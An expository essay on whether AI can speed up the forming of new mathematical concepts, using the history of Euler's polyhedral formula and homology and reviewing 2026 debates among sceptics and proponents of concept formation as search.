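# Whether AI can speed up the forming of new concepts, and not only the solving of stated problems

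## Solving a stated problem and finding the right one to state

Forming a concept means making a new definition, distinction or question that later work can build on. This differs from solving a stated problem, which means answering a question precise enough that people can recognise a proposed answer as right or wrong. "Is every even number above 2 the sum of two primes?" is a stated problem, though a hard one. "What is a hole?" is not a stated problem until someone settles what would count as an answer.

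By late 2026, AI systems had solved many famous stated problems in mathematics, but researchers disagree about whether the same systems can speed up the forming of new concepts. The answer matters for AI alignment, the effort to get AI systems to pursue the aims their developers or users intend. Parts of that field still lack agreed definitions, and some of its researchers hope to hand much of their work to AI.

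The difference is easiest to see in a case that mathematicians settled long ago. A good example from geometry began in 1750 with some counting.

### A cube and a picture frame

A cube has 8 vertices (corners), 12 edges and 6 faces. Subtracting the number of edges from the number of vertices and adding the number of faces gives V − E + F = 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. A pyramid on a square base gives 5 − 8 + 5 = 2. The Swiss mathematician Leonhard Euler noticed that the answer kept coming out as 2, and on 14 November 1750 he wrote to his friend Christian Goldbach about it. As *The Polyhedral Formula* translates it, Euler's theorem covers "every solid enclosed by plane faces". A St Petersburg journal first published the claim in 1758, in Euler's *Elements of the doctrine of solids*.

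A wooden picture frame made of four square bars with diagonal joints is a solid enclosed by plane faces. It has 16 vertices, 4 at each joint. It has 32 edges, because each bar has 4 long ones and each joint has 4 short ones. It has 16 faces, 4 on each bar. Vertices minus edges plus faces is therefore 16 − 32 + 16 = 0, so the claim that this sum is always 2 is false.

Sanding away the diagonal lines on the front and back of the frame makes the problem worse. The front and back each become a single ring-shaped face, so the frame now has 16 vertices, 24 edges and 10 faces, and 16 − 24 + 10 = 2. The result for the same piece of wood is therefore 0 or 2, depending on what counts as a face.

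The obvious repair, to say that the formula holds for solids without holes and that each hole changes the total by some fixed amount, requires a way to count holes. If three shafts drilled into a ball meet in the middle, they leave three openings, but one could argue for one branching hole, or two, or three. Michigan Tech's *The Euler-Poincaré Formula* uses a ball with three tunnels to show how awkward the count can be. Aggarwal, Kim and colleagues (2026) built a program to recover the concept that eventually settled the matter. They note in *Discovering mathematical concepts through a multi-agent system* that the everyday idea of a hole is ambiguous and that this caused mathematicians real difficulty.

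In 1758, the question "for exactly which solids is the answer 2, and what is it for the others?" was not yet a stated problem, though it looked like one.

### From Euler to Poincaré

In *Proofs and Refutations (I)*, the philosopher Imre Lakatos (1963) retold this history as an argument in an imaginary classroom, with the documentary record in the footnotes. He called the dialogue a rational reconstruction and conceded in at least one place that a pupil's version is historically false, so the footnotes are better evidence of what people actually did.

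According to one account, Euler was trying to classify solids, not to find a formula. Polygons are easy to sort by their number of sides, but counting faces does not sort solids as well, since a cube and a pyramid on a pentagon both have six. Lakatos held that the key to Euler's result was inventing the concepts of vertex and edge. Euler had to introduce a new word for the edge of a solid, *acies*, because the old one applied to flat figures.

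More than a century before Euler, Descartes had written down two facts about the flat angles at the corners of a solid's faces. There are 2F + 2V − 4 of them, and there are twice as many of them as edges. (A cube has 24, which fits both.) Equating the two counts and halving gives Euler's formula, but Descartes never took that step. Lakatos's explanation is that he still thought in terms of angles and faces, and so had no reason to. Malkevitch (2004), in *Euler's Polyhedral Formula*, is more cautious, noting that Euler too kept a fairly conventional picture of a vertex as a solid angle, and that able mathematicians often miss a step that looks natural in hindsight. It is hard to say how much of the discovery was a new concept and how much was luck, but it plainly did not need a longer chain of deduction than Descartes could manage.

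Euler admitted that he had no firm proof and worked through eight classes of examples instead, as the Mathematical Association of America describes. His later attempt at a proof was faulty. Malkevitch credits the first correct one to Legendre, and in 1811 Cauchy found another, which Lakatos presents with a surface of thin rubber:

1. Remove one face of the solid and stretch the rest flat. For a cube this leaves 8 − 12 + 5 = 1.
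2. Draw diagonals until every face is a triangle. Each diagonal adds one edge and one face, so the total stays put: 8 − 17 + 10 = 1.
3. Strip off the triangles one at a time, in a suitable order. Each removal takes away either an edge and a face, or two edges, a vertex and a face, and neither changes the total.
4. One triangle remains, with 3 − 3 + 1 = 1. Put back the face from the first step and the answer is 2.

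About a year later Antoine-Jean Lhuilier published the picture frame as a counterexample. He had a second one, a cube with a cube-shaped cavity, which gives 16 − 24 + 12 = 4. The idea came from a friend's mineral collection, where he had seen one crystal enclosed in another.

Some mathematicians responded by excluding the awkward objects, which Lakatos called "monster-barring". As late as 1890, Ernest de Jonquières argued that the frame was not a true polyhedron (a solid with flat faces). He held that for a true polyhedron, every point of space lies on at least one plane that cuts the solid in a single polygon, and no such plane exists for a point in the frame's opening. One of Lakatos's pupils suggests saving time by defining a polyhedron as anything for which V − E + F = 2.

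Near the end of Lakatos's dialogue, though, a pupil defends the monster-barrers. When Euler wrote, nobody who said "polyhedron" had picture frames in mind, and the formula was true of the solids they did have in mind. Those who offered the frame as a counterexample had stretched the word and refuted a claim nobody had made. Whether the frame refutes Euler therefore depends on what "polyhedron" ought to cover, and no proof can decide that.

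A better response was to ask which step of Cauchy's proof fails for the frame. The first step fails, because the frame's surface can't be stretched flat after one face is removed. That step can be turned into a condition. An object is "simple" if its surface, minus one face, can be stretched flat without tearing, and the formula is claimed only for simple objects. The second step also fails for the sanded frame, since a line drawn across a ring-shaped face from its outer rim to its inner one adds an edge without adding a face. This gives another condition, that no face may have a hole in it. Lakatos called such ideas proof-generated concepts. Nobody would have thought of "simple" by looking at solids, and it covers things that nobody had counted as polyhedra, such as a globe with a political map on it, provided that no country or sea is ring-shaped.

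The number of holes came out of similar work. Sawing through the frame at one joint doubles the 4 vertices and 4 edges there and adds two faces, so the count becomes 20 − 36 + 18 = 2. The frame is now an ordinary bent bar. One cut raised the total by 2, so an object that needs *n* such cuts to reach 2 must have started at 2 − 2*n*. By 1879 Reinhold Hoppe was defining the number of tunnels as the number of cuts an object can take and still hang together. The ball with three shafts takes two, because if one opening is widened until the ball spreads out into a plate, the other two shafts become holes through the plate. Lakatos emphasised that this definition came from attempts to prove and refute Lhuilier's own generalisation of the formula, which failed on branching tunnels, and not from anyone setting out to clarify the vague word "tunnel".

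Riemann, Jordan and Betti, among others, studied how surfaces and higher-dimensional spaces are connected, and according to MacTutor's *A history of Topology*, Henri Poincaré made the subject rigorous in 1895 by introducing homology. Herreman (1997) describes the original notation, in which Poincaré wrote v₁ + v₂ + … ∼ 0 when the pieces v₁, v₂ and so on together make up the whole boundary of something lying in the space. He combined these relations like equations. Every closed loop on the surface of a cube is the boundary of some patch, but on the frame, neither a loop around one bar nor a loop that follows the opening is a boundary. Those two loops are independent of each other, and every other loop on the frame is equivalent to some combination of them.

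In the modern version one counts three things: b₀, the number of separate pieces; b₁, the number of independent loops that bound nothing; and b₂, the number of independent closed surfaces. For a surface in the shape of a cube these are 1, 0 and 1, and for the frame 1, 2 and 1. Now let *p* be the number of independent boundaries that edges have (an edge's boundary is its two ends) and *q* the number that faces have. Elementary algebra gives b₀ = V − *p*, b₁ = E − *p* − *q* and b₂ = F − *q*. Hence

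b₀ − b₁ + b₂ = V − E + F,

because *p* and *q* cancel. For the frame both *p* and *q* are 15, and 1 − 2 + 1 = 0. Mathematicians call this number the Euler characteristic. It takes more work to show that b₀, b₁ and b₂ stay the same however one draws the edges on a surface, but the identity itself is a matter of three lines. Mathematicians needed 137 years after Euler's paper to arrive at the definitions that make it so short.

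### Proving, conjecturing, defining and choosing the question

Much of the argument about AI and concepts goes wrong because people run together four activities that the polyhedra keep fairly distinct.

Proving means establishing a claim whose terms are already fixed, as Legendre did, in steps a reader can check. Conjecturing means guessing a claim that might be true, as Euler did after a lot of counting. A conjecture can be valuable without a proof because, as Malkevitch observes, nobody can prove a conjecture that nobody has made. A counterexample can quickly refute it.

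A definition is harder to judge than a solution to a stated problem. Hoppe's number of cuts and Jonquières's rule about planes are both clear, and no counterexample can refute either, since a definition makes no claim. Mathematicians kept Hoppe's and forgot Jonquières's because of what each let them prove, and that took time to find out.

The choice of question is even harder to judge. Euler wanted to sort solids. Cauchy's successors became interested in surfaces, and then in when one surface can deform into another, and Poincaré proved the general formula in that setting. This change removed some old difficulties. The cube with a cavity, for example, stopped being an exception once people looked at surfaces, because it has two of them. Aggarwal and colleagues quote the mathematician Alexander Grothendieck, who held that seeing a question no one had seen is often decisive and that the proof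 may be trivial.

A problem's formulation consists of its definitions and its question. Reframing is replacing a formulation because the old one blocked progress. Lakatos's main lesson was that formulating, proving and reframing happen in no fixed order. The concept "simple" came from a failed proof, and the proof came from a conjecture about a class of objects that nobody had properly defined. This counts against the view that people first settle the concepts and only then hand over the proving.

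### Which kind of creativity is in dispute

Margaret Boden, a British cognitive scientist, distinguished three kinds of creativity, and her distinction has become standard in discussions of machine creativity. Duede's *AI and the Decentering of Disciplinary Creativity* summarises them as combinational creativity, which puts existing ideas together; exploratory creativity, which extends an existing conceptual framework; and transformational creativity, which radically alters the framework. Boden counts a result as creative if it is novel, surprising and valuable.

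Euler's examination of eight classes of solids was exploration, and treating a crystal as a rubber sheet is close to pure combination. Homology transformed the conceptual space by letting mathematicians, after 1895, ask and answer questions about surfaces and higher-dimensional objects that made no sense as questions about solids with corners. Proving an old conjecture can require very sophisticated combination and exploration, as the AI proofs of 2026 did, without changing the framework in which the conjecture is stated. Whether AI systems can do transformational work, or help people do it sooner, is still disputed.

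The line is not sharp, however, because ordinary proofs also need small new ideas. *On the Mechanical Creation of Mathematical Concepts* (Asvin G., 2026) gives the example of a chessboard with two diagonally opposite corners removed. The problem is to decide whether 31 dominoes can cover the remaining 62 squares. Trying arrangements teaches almost nothing, since each failure rules out only that arrangement. The solver has to introduce colour, which the puzzle does not mention. On a board coloured in the usual way, every domino covers one square of each colour. The missing corners share a colour, so 30 squares of one colour and 32 of the other remain, and no covering exists.

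The Königsberg bridge problem is a similar case. The city had seven bridges between four areas of land, and people wondered whether a walk could cross each bridge exactly once. Euler counted the bridges at each area instead of looking for routes. Mathematicians now call this number the degree. A walker who enters an area must also leave it, so only the areas where the walk starts and ends can have an odd number of bridges. In Königsberg, one area had five bridges and the other three had three each, so no such walk was possible.

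Both puzzles were stated problems, and both needed a concept that the statement did not supply. Aggarwal and colleagues suspect that the same is true of proving a minor lemma, though they grant that evidence at that scale is much harder to document. Asvin G. offers a rough measure of a concept's size, which is how many problems it helps with. A concept that helps with only one problem is closer to a trick. Colouring helps with somewhat more, the degree of a vertex settles every puzzle of the Königsberg type, and homology opened up a branch of mathematics. A new definition in an AI proof therefore counts for little until we know what other problems it helps with.

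## The view that solving problems does not show an ability to form concepts

Mathematicians have long taken a solved problem as a sign that somebody had a new idea. The practical reason, according to Windows on Theory's *Math after AI* (2026), is that solving an open problem is the easiest way to verify that work is both new and interesting. Sceptics about AI's ability to form concepts accept that AI now solves very hard problems, but they hold that a solution no longer shows that there was a new idea, because a machine can solve a problem without finding the kind of idea a person would have needed.

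### Why a theorem used to guarantee an idea

In *The fall of the theorem economy* (2026), David Bessis, a mathematician who left research to found a machine-learning company, uses his own career to argue that solving problems does not show an ability to form concepts. He considers a theorem in Garside theory, a small branch of algebra, his second-best result, though its proof takes only a few pages. The preliminaries were even easier, and mostly meant going through a dozen or so older papers and replacing their axioms with slightly more general ones. The hard part was sensing that something like the theorem should be true and finding definitions that made it easy to express. He never submitted the paper to a journal, but he used one of its definitions to solve a classical problem in his field, the K(π,1) conjecture for finite complex reflection groups, and that solution made his name. Bessis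 calls the part of himself that solved the conjecture "a social parasite" of the part that wrote the definitions.

He explains the old habit by saying that proving theorems is extremely hard for human minds, so people could advance only by patiently building concepts and getting used to them. Anyone who settled a big conjecture had almost certainly found a new concept along the way. A machine that handles long proofs better than people do does not need to work this way, so it may prove a theorem without finding a new concept.

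Bessis wrote this in April 2026, when the evidence was still thin. That month the mathematician Terence Tao described AI's record in Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) as "scattered successes among a big sea of unreported failures". Bessis nevertheless imagined an AI lab proving the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open question about prime numbers, about a year later. He guessed the proof would take 2,000,000 lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The actual proof came after seven months and was several times longer. Bessis quoted his forecast in *Beyond the theorem economy* (2026), and the event made his case stronger.

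### What other sceptics claimed, and when

Before any of the big proofs of 2026, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a former alignment researcher, wrote in online comments that "originarily producing math concepts", which roughly means creating them from the ground up rather than taking them from people, would be "a fairly strong indicator of general intelligence". Applying an obvious known idea to a problem where nobody had happened to try it would count for much less. This standard was easy to defend at the time. By the end of 2025, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *The Month AI Conquered Math* (2026), AI was better at mathematics than students but worse than professors. When a reader asked whether AI's solutions to unsolved problems had changed Benson-Tilsen's mind, the only examples the reader could offer were two of the many problems left by Paul Erdős and an inequality that people had found and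 proved in collaboration with AI.

In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which held that among *n* points in a plane the number of pairs exactly one unit apart can grow only slightly faster than *n*. The mathematician Federico Aschieri, adjusting his terms in response to such results, distinguished in *Mechanical Intelligence and Creative Intelligence* between acquiring existing concepts, which he called mechanical, and inventing new ones, which he called creative. He judged that current AI designs did not appear able to develop theories.

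Two more famous conjectures were settled by the end of July. In *What Is Creativity?*, Aschieri conceded that "mechanical" now sounded dismissive, because adapting known methods to a problem open for decades takes real originality. He renamed the two abilities analytic and synthetic intelligence. Analytic intelligence solves problems by analysing and modifying known concepts, and he thought AI already had plenty of it, in some cases more than humans. Synthetic intelligence makes new concepts that are "general and worthwhile in their own right". He also dropped his unconditional prediction and said that if AI is routinely solving very hard problems by the end of 2027 without creating important new concepts, he will conclude that it has reached a fundamental limit.

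In August, Benjamin Collas, a mathematician at Kyoto University, argued in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI* (2026) that machines had so far produced counterexamples and solutions to open problems. He wrote that no system yet did the other half of the work, which is deciding "which definitions are worth making and which objects deserve names". Later that month, the security technologist Bruce Schneier and the mathematician Kasra Rafi reviewed the year's results in *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics—at Least Not Yet* (2026), on Schneier's site. They wrote that some results were counterexamples to statements that people had been trying to prove, and that the rest applied known techniques where experts had not thought to use them. They described current systems as very strong at searching and recombining but "weak at building any deep and sustained new theory", and guessed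 that AI would gain this ability "sooner rather than later".

When Schneier and Rafi wrote in August, the Riemann hypothesis was "no closer to being solved than it was a week ago", according to Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem*. OpenAI released a proof of the Navier–Stokes problem in fluid dynamics in September and hundreds of further solutions in October, and the Riemann proof followed on 20 November. Schneier and Rafi could reasonably describe the results as relatively low-hanging fruit in August, but that description no longer fits. Their remark about theory-building is a separate claim that needs its own arguments. Sceptics have three, which they often treat as one although each predicts something different.

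### Training rewards need a test

Labs teach models to solve problems largely by reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and training adjusts it towards those that score well. In mathematics, a proof checker can supply the score. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) points out that the checker does not test whether a proof is legible, and that the reader's verdict "is not a reward at all".

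Aschieri applies the same reasoning to definitions. Suppose a model spends 10,000 steps building a new set of basic concepts. Those steps will be scored as useless or neutral, because they have not yet solved any part of the problem. The model must also choose from a practically infinite number of possible definitions and axioms, with no way to tell which are nonsense.

His historical example is linear algebra. Hermann Grassmann published a coordinate-free theory of space in 1844, and mathematicians ignored it for decades. Giuseppe Peano turned it into the modern definition of a vector space in 1888. It is hard to imagine a score computed in 1844 that would have picked out Grassmann's book.

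Collas argues that training a second model to rate definitions would not solve the problem, because that model would only learn to match an existing standard. In Collas's view, a concept's worth depends on what people can later build on it, "a fact not available at ranking time".

For small concepts, the argument is weaker than it looks. Aschieri's 10,000 steps are wasted only if training scores each step by itself. If training scores the finished attempt, as a proof checker does, a successful attempt gets credit for everything in it, including a definition made halfway through. Euler's count of the bridges at each area of Königsberg would be rewarded this way, because it settles the puzzle within the same attempt. A concept goes unrewarded if it helps only after the attempt ends or in another problem. Asvin G. measures a concept's size by the number of problems it helps with. Larger concepts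 are therefore harder to reward, because a smaller share of their value falls within any one attempt.

The length of an attempt then matters a great deal, an objection Aschieri raises to his own view. Nobody trains students on problems that require deep new insights, because that would take impossibly long. Students work through increasingly difficult exercises, much as models do, and have their first deep insights when a doctorate gives them years on one question. Models that run for weeks or months might progress in the same way. His reservation is that models have limited working memory and no efficient way to write what they learn into their own networks. These are real handicaps, but they are engineering problems with no special connection to concepts.

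Human mathematicians were also rewarded for proving theorems. Bessis summarises his profession's unwritten rules as "definitions are worth zero points", with the best jobs going to those who proved the hardest theorems. Mathematicians formed concepts anyway, because they could not prove much without them. This is good evidence that a reward for proofs can produce concepts. It also suggests that the reward will stop producing them when the solver can find proofs without them.

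If the argument is right, AI should do well where answers are easy to check and lag where they are not, and longer attempts should only partly close the gap. In November 2026, ten days before the Riemann announcement, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, described "a growing chasm" between work that is easy to check and work that is not. They point out that most evaluations of how far AI can automate AI research use tasks whose success is easy to verify. When they had agents carry out open-ended research instead, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers. They call these first results and plan to repeat the tests with better models. The finding fits the argument but is indirect evidence about concepts, since a paper can fail because of a careless experiment or a bad choice of topic.

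### Models recombine what people have written

The second argument is that a model trained on human writing can rearrange what it has learned but cannot go beyond it. The first major example was the unit distance result. The mathematician Thomas Bloom, whom Aschieri quotes, was surprised by the news, but less so once he saw that the construction was a natural, though highly non-trivial, generalisation of Erdős's.

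Aschieri contrasts this counterexample with the one Hannah Cairo found at 17, which disproved the Mizohata–Takeuchi conjecture, a 40-year-old claim about waves. Mathematicians went on to apply her methods in many other contexts. A counterexample can therefore have conceptual value, and how people later use its method is a better guide to that value than the type of result.

Some broader evidence comes from a study Collas cites, which compared ideas from language models with those in human papers. It found that the models' ideas covered a narrower range and were concentrated on "bridge-like opportunities and synthesis methods".

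It is hard to say what recombination excludes. In July, Aschieri defined analytic reasoning as thought whose conceptual ingredients are already in the premises, the desired conclusion, or established techniques from the literature. On that definition, a synthetic step becomes analytic once somebody publishes it. The colouring argument for the dominoes was synthetic for whoever thought of it first, but it is analytic today because every textbook on puzzles has it. His looser May definition also allowed ideas merely *similar* to established ones, so it would count much of what people call invention as analytic.

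A result from logic supports Aschieri. In most mathematical theories, some questions can only be answered with ideas that appear in neither the assumptions nor the conclusion. But the result doesn't specify where the missing idea comes from, and a solver may take it from a distant field, as the model did when it applied algebraic number theory to a question about points in a plane. Schneier and Rafi themselves count recognising such a connection as a form of creativity.

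The most direct reply came from a reader of Aschieri's essay, who pointed out that Grigori Perelman's proof of the Poincaré conjecture relied on Richard Hamilton's earlier work on Ricci flow, a way of gradually smoothing a curved space. If creativity means owing nothing to the past, people lack it too. Aschieri's own account of linear algebra supports a similar conclusion. He describes awkward notation that was improved through small tweaks and the slow removal of clutter, with "no need for a single Einstein". If frameworks usually develop this way, a system that recombines ideas well and keeps its results might develop one. To rule this out, Aschieri would have to show that some step in the two centuries he describes could not have come from any amount of modification.

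A case from the spring of 2026 is also hard to reconcile with the idea that models only follow the literature. Physics World reported that a language model had solved an Erdős problem that people had worked on for 60 years. Mathematicians had started from Erdős's own probabilistic framing, but the model took another route that led to a correct proof in less than a page. This was less than a full reframing, because the question stayed the same, but the model departed from an approach that had held people up for decades.

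Some people predicted from the recombination argument that AI would fail on problems that need new theory. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* describes one such prediction, that automated provers would fail on most theorems whose present proofs rely on "abstraction, conceptualization" and a developed theory. The provers would only add small extensions to what people had built, as the chess engine Stockfish does with human chess theory.

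The neuroscientist Tony Zador recounts in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof* that Tao said in March 2026 that a problem like the Riemann hypothesis would probably need a new type of mathematics, or a link between areas that nobody had connected. In October, five weeks before the proof, Tao said that AI still could not tackle the problem, and suggested that people and AI together might make further progress around 2050.

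Zador, who warns that he is no mathematician, adds that as far as mathematicians can yet tell, the result needed no new kind of mathematics. If that holds up, the sceptics underestimated what recombination could do, but they were right that a problem can be solved without forming a new concept. The result also makes their point matter less to anyone who only wants problems solved, since a problem that seems to need a new theory may be solvable without one.

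What remains of the argument is the prediction that mathematicians will rarely adopt a definition from an AI proof and build on it, however many problems AI solves. Benson-Tilsen said in advance that it would be "surprising / alarming / confusing" if mathematicians began reading lots of concepts straight out of models' reasoning and using them in further theory. Benson-Tilsen then softened this test, allowing that such concepts might turn out to be available without much progress towards general intelligence.

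### A result nobody understands adds no concept

The remaining argument is more about the readers of proofs than about machines. The philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede made it after the Riemann announcement, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*. They write that for most of history nobody could prove a theorem without grasping the ideas that make it true. Other mathematicians could then use those ideas, and in this way proofs sustained and extended the discipline. A formal proof spells out every inference so that a machine can check it "without recourse to intelligibility". It can therefore establish a theorem with certainty without conveying the ideas behind it. Duede had already argued in 2025 that some uses of AI displace a discipline's creativity.

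The general point predates the proofs of 2026. *Epistemic Value of Proof* disputes the standard view that correctness is the goal of proving, and it describes the forecast that AI would outpace people at proving as "soothsaying". Events since then have favored the forecast, but they don't affect the argument about correctness.

Bessis reached a similar conclusion in April from a case in which Math Inc. had used AI to translate the mathematician Maryna Viazovska's results into about 200,000 lines of Lean. The people who maintain Lean's main library, Mathlib, give each part clean definitions that other work can use. The translation was correct but lacked such definitions, so nobody could easily build on it.

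Opacity can be temporary, however. In a lecture quoted in *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026), Tao urged mathematicians to give less credit for being first and more for digesting proofs, until a result is "given its right proof rather than its first proof". Repairs to Cauchy's proof of the polyhedral formula yielded concepts in the same way. Collas notes that after AI found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a 1939 question about polynomial maps, mathematicians began asking what they could learn from it about the statement. Failed attempts can also supply something to digest. Live Science's *'This is what happened with Claude and me'* reports that Claude's unsuccessful attempt on the Riemann hypothesis led a mathematician to a breakthrough.

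AI proofs are not always opaque. The Erdős proof, for example, is less than a page long. Arul Shankar, one of the mathematicians Aschieri quotes on the unit distance result, called its proof "a clean execution of a very beautiful idea" and said it was well written up.

If the argument is right, an unread proof will lead to little new work until somebody explains it, and explanations will be slow to come if the profession gives no credit for them. The early evidence from the Riemann proof fits this. McBurnett reports that days after the announcement the mathematician Kevin Buzzard said "we don't even know why the theorem is true". The argument shows that people have not yet gained a concept, but it does not show that the system formed none on the way, as sceptics sometimes conclude. No human has read all 17 million lines of the proof, so nobody knows whether they contain a definition worth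 keeping.

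## The view that forming concepts is a kind of search and that AI has begun to do it

The 17 million lines of the Riemann proof may contain a definition worth keeping, and some researchers think a program could find it. They see a concept as essentially a useful abbreviation, and they think a system that has proved thousands of theorems is well placed to detect what it keeps repeating.

### Naming what keeps recurring

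Group theory, the algebra of symmetry, has a good example. A group is a collection of operations that one can carry out in succession and always undo. The six ways to pick up an equal-sided paper triangle and put it back in its own outline form a group. Three are turns, including the turn through zero degrees, and three are flips. A subgroup is a smaller collection within a group that is itself a group. The three turns form a subgroup, and so does any one flip together with the zero-degree turn.

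Suppose N and H are subgroups of the same group, and somebody wants to show that the operations "one from N, then one from H" also form a subgroup. Doing two of these in a row gives n₁h₁n₂h₂, which has its parts in the wrong order. Writing h₁⁻¹ for the operation that undoes h₁, one can rearrange:

n₁h₁n₂h₂ = n₁(h₁n₂h₁⁻¹)h₁h₂.

This has the right form if the bracket belongs to N. The same expression appears in proofs about maps between groups. Let f be a map that preserves the way operations combine, and let N be everything that f sends to "do nothing". Then f(gng⁻¹) = f(g)f(n)f(g)⁻¹ = f(g)f(g)⁻¹, which is also "do nothing", so gng⁻¹ always belongs to N.

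Mathematicians call a subgroup N *normal* if gng⁻¹ belongs to N for every n in N and every g in the group. The turns of the triangle form a normal subgroup, since flipping, turning and flipping back amounts to a turn. A subgroup with only one flip is not normal, since turning, flipping and turning back gives a flip about a different line. Asvin G. thinks "normal subgroup" probably got its name because group theorists kept needing the same hypothesis. He suggests that a program could also look for proof structures that recur and turn them into definitions, and this procedure is clear enough to automate.

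One can even calculate when a name is worth having. Aryal (2026), in *Studying proof data with proof theory*, gives a rule for a piece of formal proof that has |p| steps and occurs *u* times. Naming the piece shortens the proof if

(*u* − 1) · |p| > *u* + 1.

The left side is the copying that the name saves, and the right side is the length added by introducing and using it. A ten-step piece is worth naming if it occurs twice, a two-step piece only if it occurs at least four times, and a piece that occurs once is never worth naming.

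Shorter proofs are also easier to find. Asvin G. considers a proof of ten steps with a hundred choices at each, which gives 100¹⁰, or 10²⁰, possible paths. If one named lemma replaces five of the steps, the proof has six steps with 101 choices at each, and the number of paths falls to about 10¹².

Names can also build on other names. Ordinary number notation works this way, so a million takes seven digits instead of a million strokes. *Compression is all you need* (2026), by Aksenov, Bodnia and colleagues, proposes that human mathematics is the part of mathematics that nested definitions, lemmas and theorems can compress. The longest proof in Mathlib takes about 600 lines, but in Lean's basic terms alone it would take about 10¹⁰⁴.

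### Too many definitions and no agreed measure of their worth

Naming things can also make the search harder, because every name adds a choice at every step. If the library gained 10,000 names and only one of them helped, the six-step proof would lie among about 10²⁴ paths, which is worse than having no names. Far more than 10,000 definitions are possible. Barkeshli, Douglas and Freedman (2026), who are sympathetic to the search view, estimate in *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* that the time needed to find a definition grows exponentially with its size.

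Their answer is to build large definitions from small ones. Suppose each extra piece multiplies the number of candidates by ten. Searching for a definition of 64 pieces would then be hopeless, with 10⁶⁴ candidates. But a program could define A from four basic pieces, B from four copies of A, and C from four copies of B. C would also contain 64 basic pieces, but each layer would require a search through only about 10⁴ candidates.

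An example they give of nested definitions starts with a magma, which is any set with a rule for combining two elements. Adding one condition at a time gives a semigroup (bracketing makes no difference), a monoid (some element leaves every element it is combined with unchanged), a group (every element has an inverse) and an abelian group (order makes no difference). Mathematicians studied groups long before anyone spoke of magmas. A program that starts from the simplest definition has to assign some value to each one before the next exists, and the value of a magma is hard to see without groups.

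The harder objection is that nobody has a general measure of which definitions are worth keeping. Barkeshli and colleagues concede this, and they describe the question of how to reward a system for a good abstraction as an open research problem. They offer several partial answers:

- **Savings.** Take the cost of writing out the whole library, then subtract the cost of the new definition and the cost of the library rewritten with it. Keep the definitions that save most.
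- **Efficiency.** Divide the complexity of a theorem's simplest proof by the length of its statement. Important theorems should be short to state and long to prove, so that quoting one saves a lot of work.
- **Performance on a fixed task.** Give a system randomly chosen equations to solve in whole numbers, and see whether its new concepts help it solve more of them.

Savings can be computed only against the existing library, so Grassmann's book would have scored badly in 1844. Efficiency can give unimportant claims a high score. For example, the claim that a certain very remote digit of π is 7 takes one line to state but may take an enormous calculation to prove. Performance on a fixed task is the best of the three, because it measures what a concept does after the system has adopted it. This partly answers Collas's complaint that a concept's worth is not known when it has to be ranked, though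 it measures worth only for that task.

Asvin G. has a more basic doubt about compression. He thinks the best concepts also raise new questions, and that opening up new mathematics in this way matters more than how much a concept compresses. Roman numerals and ordinary numerals represent the same numbers, but only someone using ordinary numerals is likely to notice that a number is divisible by 3 exactly when the sum of its digits is.

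Abbreviation and fruitful concepts may go together more often than he allows. *Mathematics for and by human cognition* (2026) describes how a system of linear equations can be written as the single equation A**x** = **b**, where A is the table of coefficients. This abbreviation makes A an object, so one can ask whether it has an inverse, a question nobody would ask about a list of equations. A program that abbreviates only for brevity might therefore find fruitful concepts by accident.

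### Whether AI provers abbreviate

Aryal measured how much AI provers shorten their proofs by introducing intermediate claims. He compiled 96 of the 524 projects in OpenAI's library of AI-written proofs and removed every intermediate claim from each proof. He then looked for repeated pieces and compared how much naming them could shorten the proof with how much the proof's own claims had shortened it. Mathlib's human contributors had achieved 73% of the possible shortening and OpenAI's models 31%. Much of the gap comes from automatic procedures, which write long repetitive passages into a proof. Among proofs that use none, the figures are 86% and 55%.

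Mathlib's polish makes it a high standard, but that is not the main explanation, because people's less polished research projects reached 61%, or 82% without automatic procedures. The models also named the wrong intermediate claims. Intermediate claims made 40% of the proofs in OpenAI's library longer, compared with 13% in Mathlib.

These results count against the idea that a system that proves many theorems will start, without being trained to, naming the patterns that recur in its proofs. They are weaker evidence about whether it could. Training a prover to find proofs does little to reward tidy ones, and Aryal mentions another model, trained to simplify proofs, that more than halved their length on competition problems. His method also counts only exact repetitions, while a mathematician's lemma usually covers many different cases. The count would therefore miss a concept such as normality,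 which matters because it applies to different subgroups in different groups.

One of his figures does not fit the abbreviation account well. Human contributors use 74% of the intermediate claims in Mathlib's proofs exactly once, and by the rule above, none of these saves any length. People evidently name steps to organise an argument as well as to shorten it, and a score based on length would leave out the first purpose.

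### New concepts from old parts

The blogger Andy Masley, in *AI can obviously create new knowledge*, partly agrees with sceptics who say that models only recombine what people have written. He argues that new knowledge is easy to make. For example, he asked Claude how many portions of avocado toast would pay for the renovation of Union Station in Washington, and learned that the answer is about half a billion, which probably nobody had known before. But he sees new concepts differently, and finds it hard to imagine that a current model would invent negative numbers if its training data contained no hint of them.

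A reader replied under the post that people did not invent negative numbers from nothing. The idea developed in pieces, and its origins before the first Chinese texts to mention it are unclear. Einstein had predecessors too. So the point Aschieri's reader made about Perelman's proof also applies to concepts.

The modern definition of negative numbers shows that a new concept can be built entirely from old ones. It uses pairs of counting numbers, including 0, where (*a*, *b*) stands for "*a* minus *b*". Two pairs (*a*, *b*) and (*c*, *d*) count as the same number if *a* + *d* = *b* + *c*. For example, (3, 5) and (0, 2) are the same number, −2, because 3 + 2 = 5 + 0. Pairs are added by adding their first entries and their second entries separately, so the definition needs only counting numbers, pairs and addition. Mathematicians wrote it down long after negative numbers were in use, so it doesn't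 show how people found them.

Combining old concepts can also yield something that neither had. Asvin G.'s example is Mendeleev's periodic table. Chemists already knew the elements' atomic weights and that some elements behave alike. Mendeleev arranged the elements by both weight and behaviour, which left gaps in the table. He used one gap to predict the weight and behaviour of an unknown element, and gallium, discovered in 1875, closely matched his prediction.

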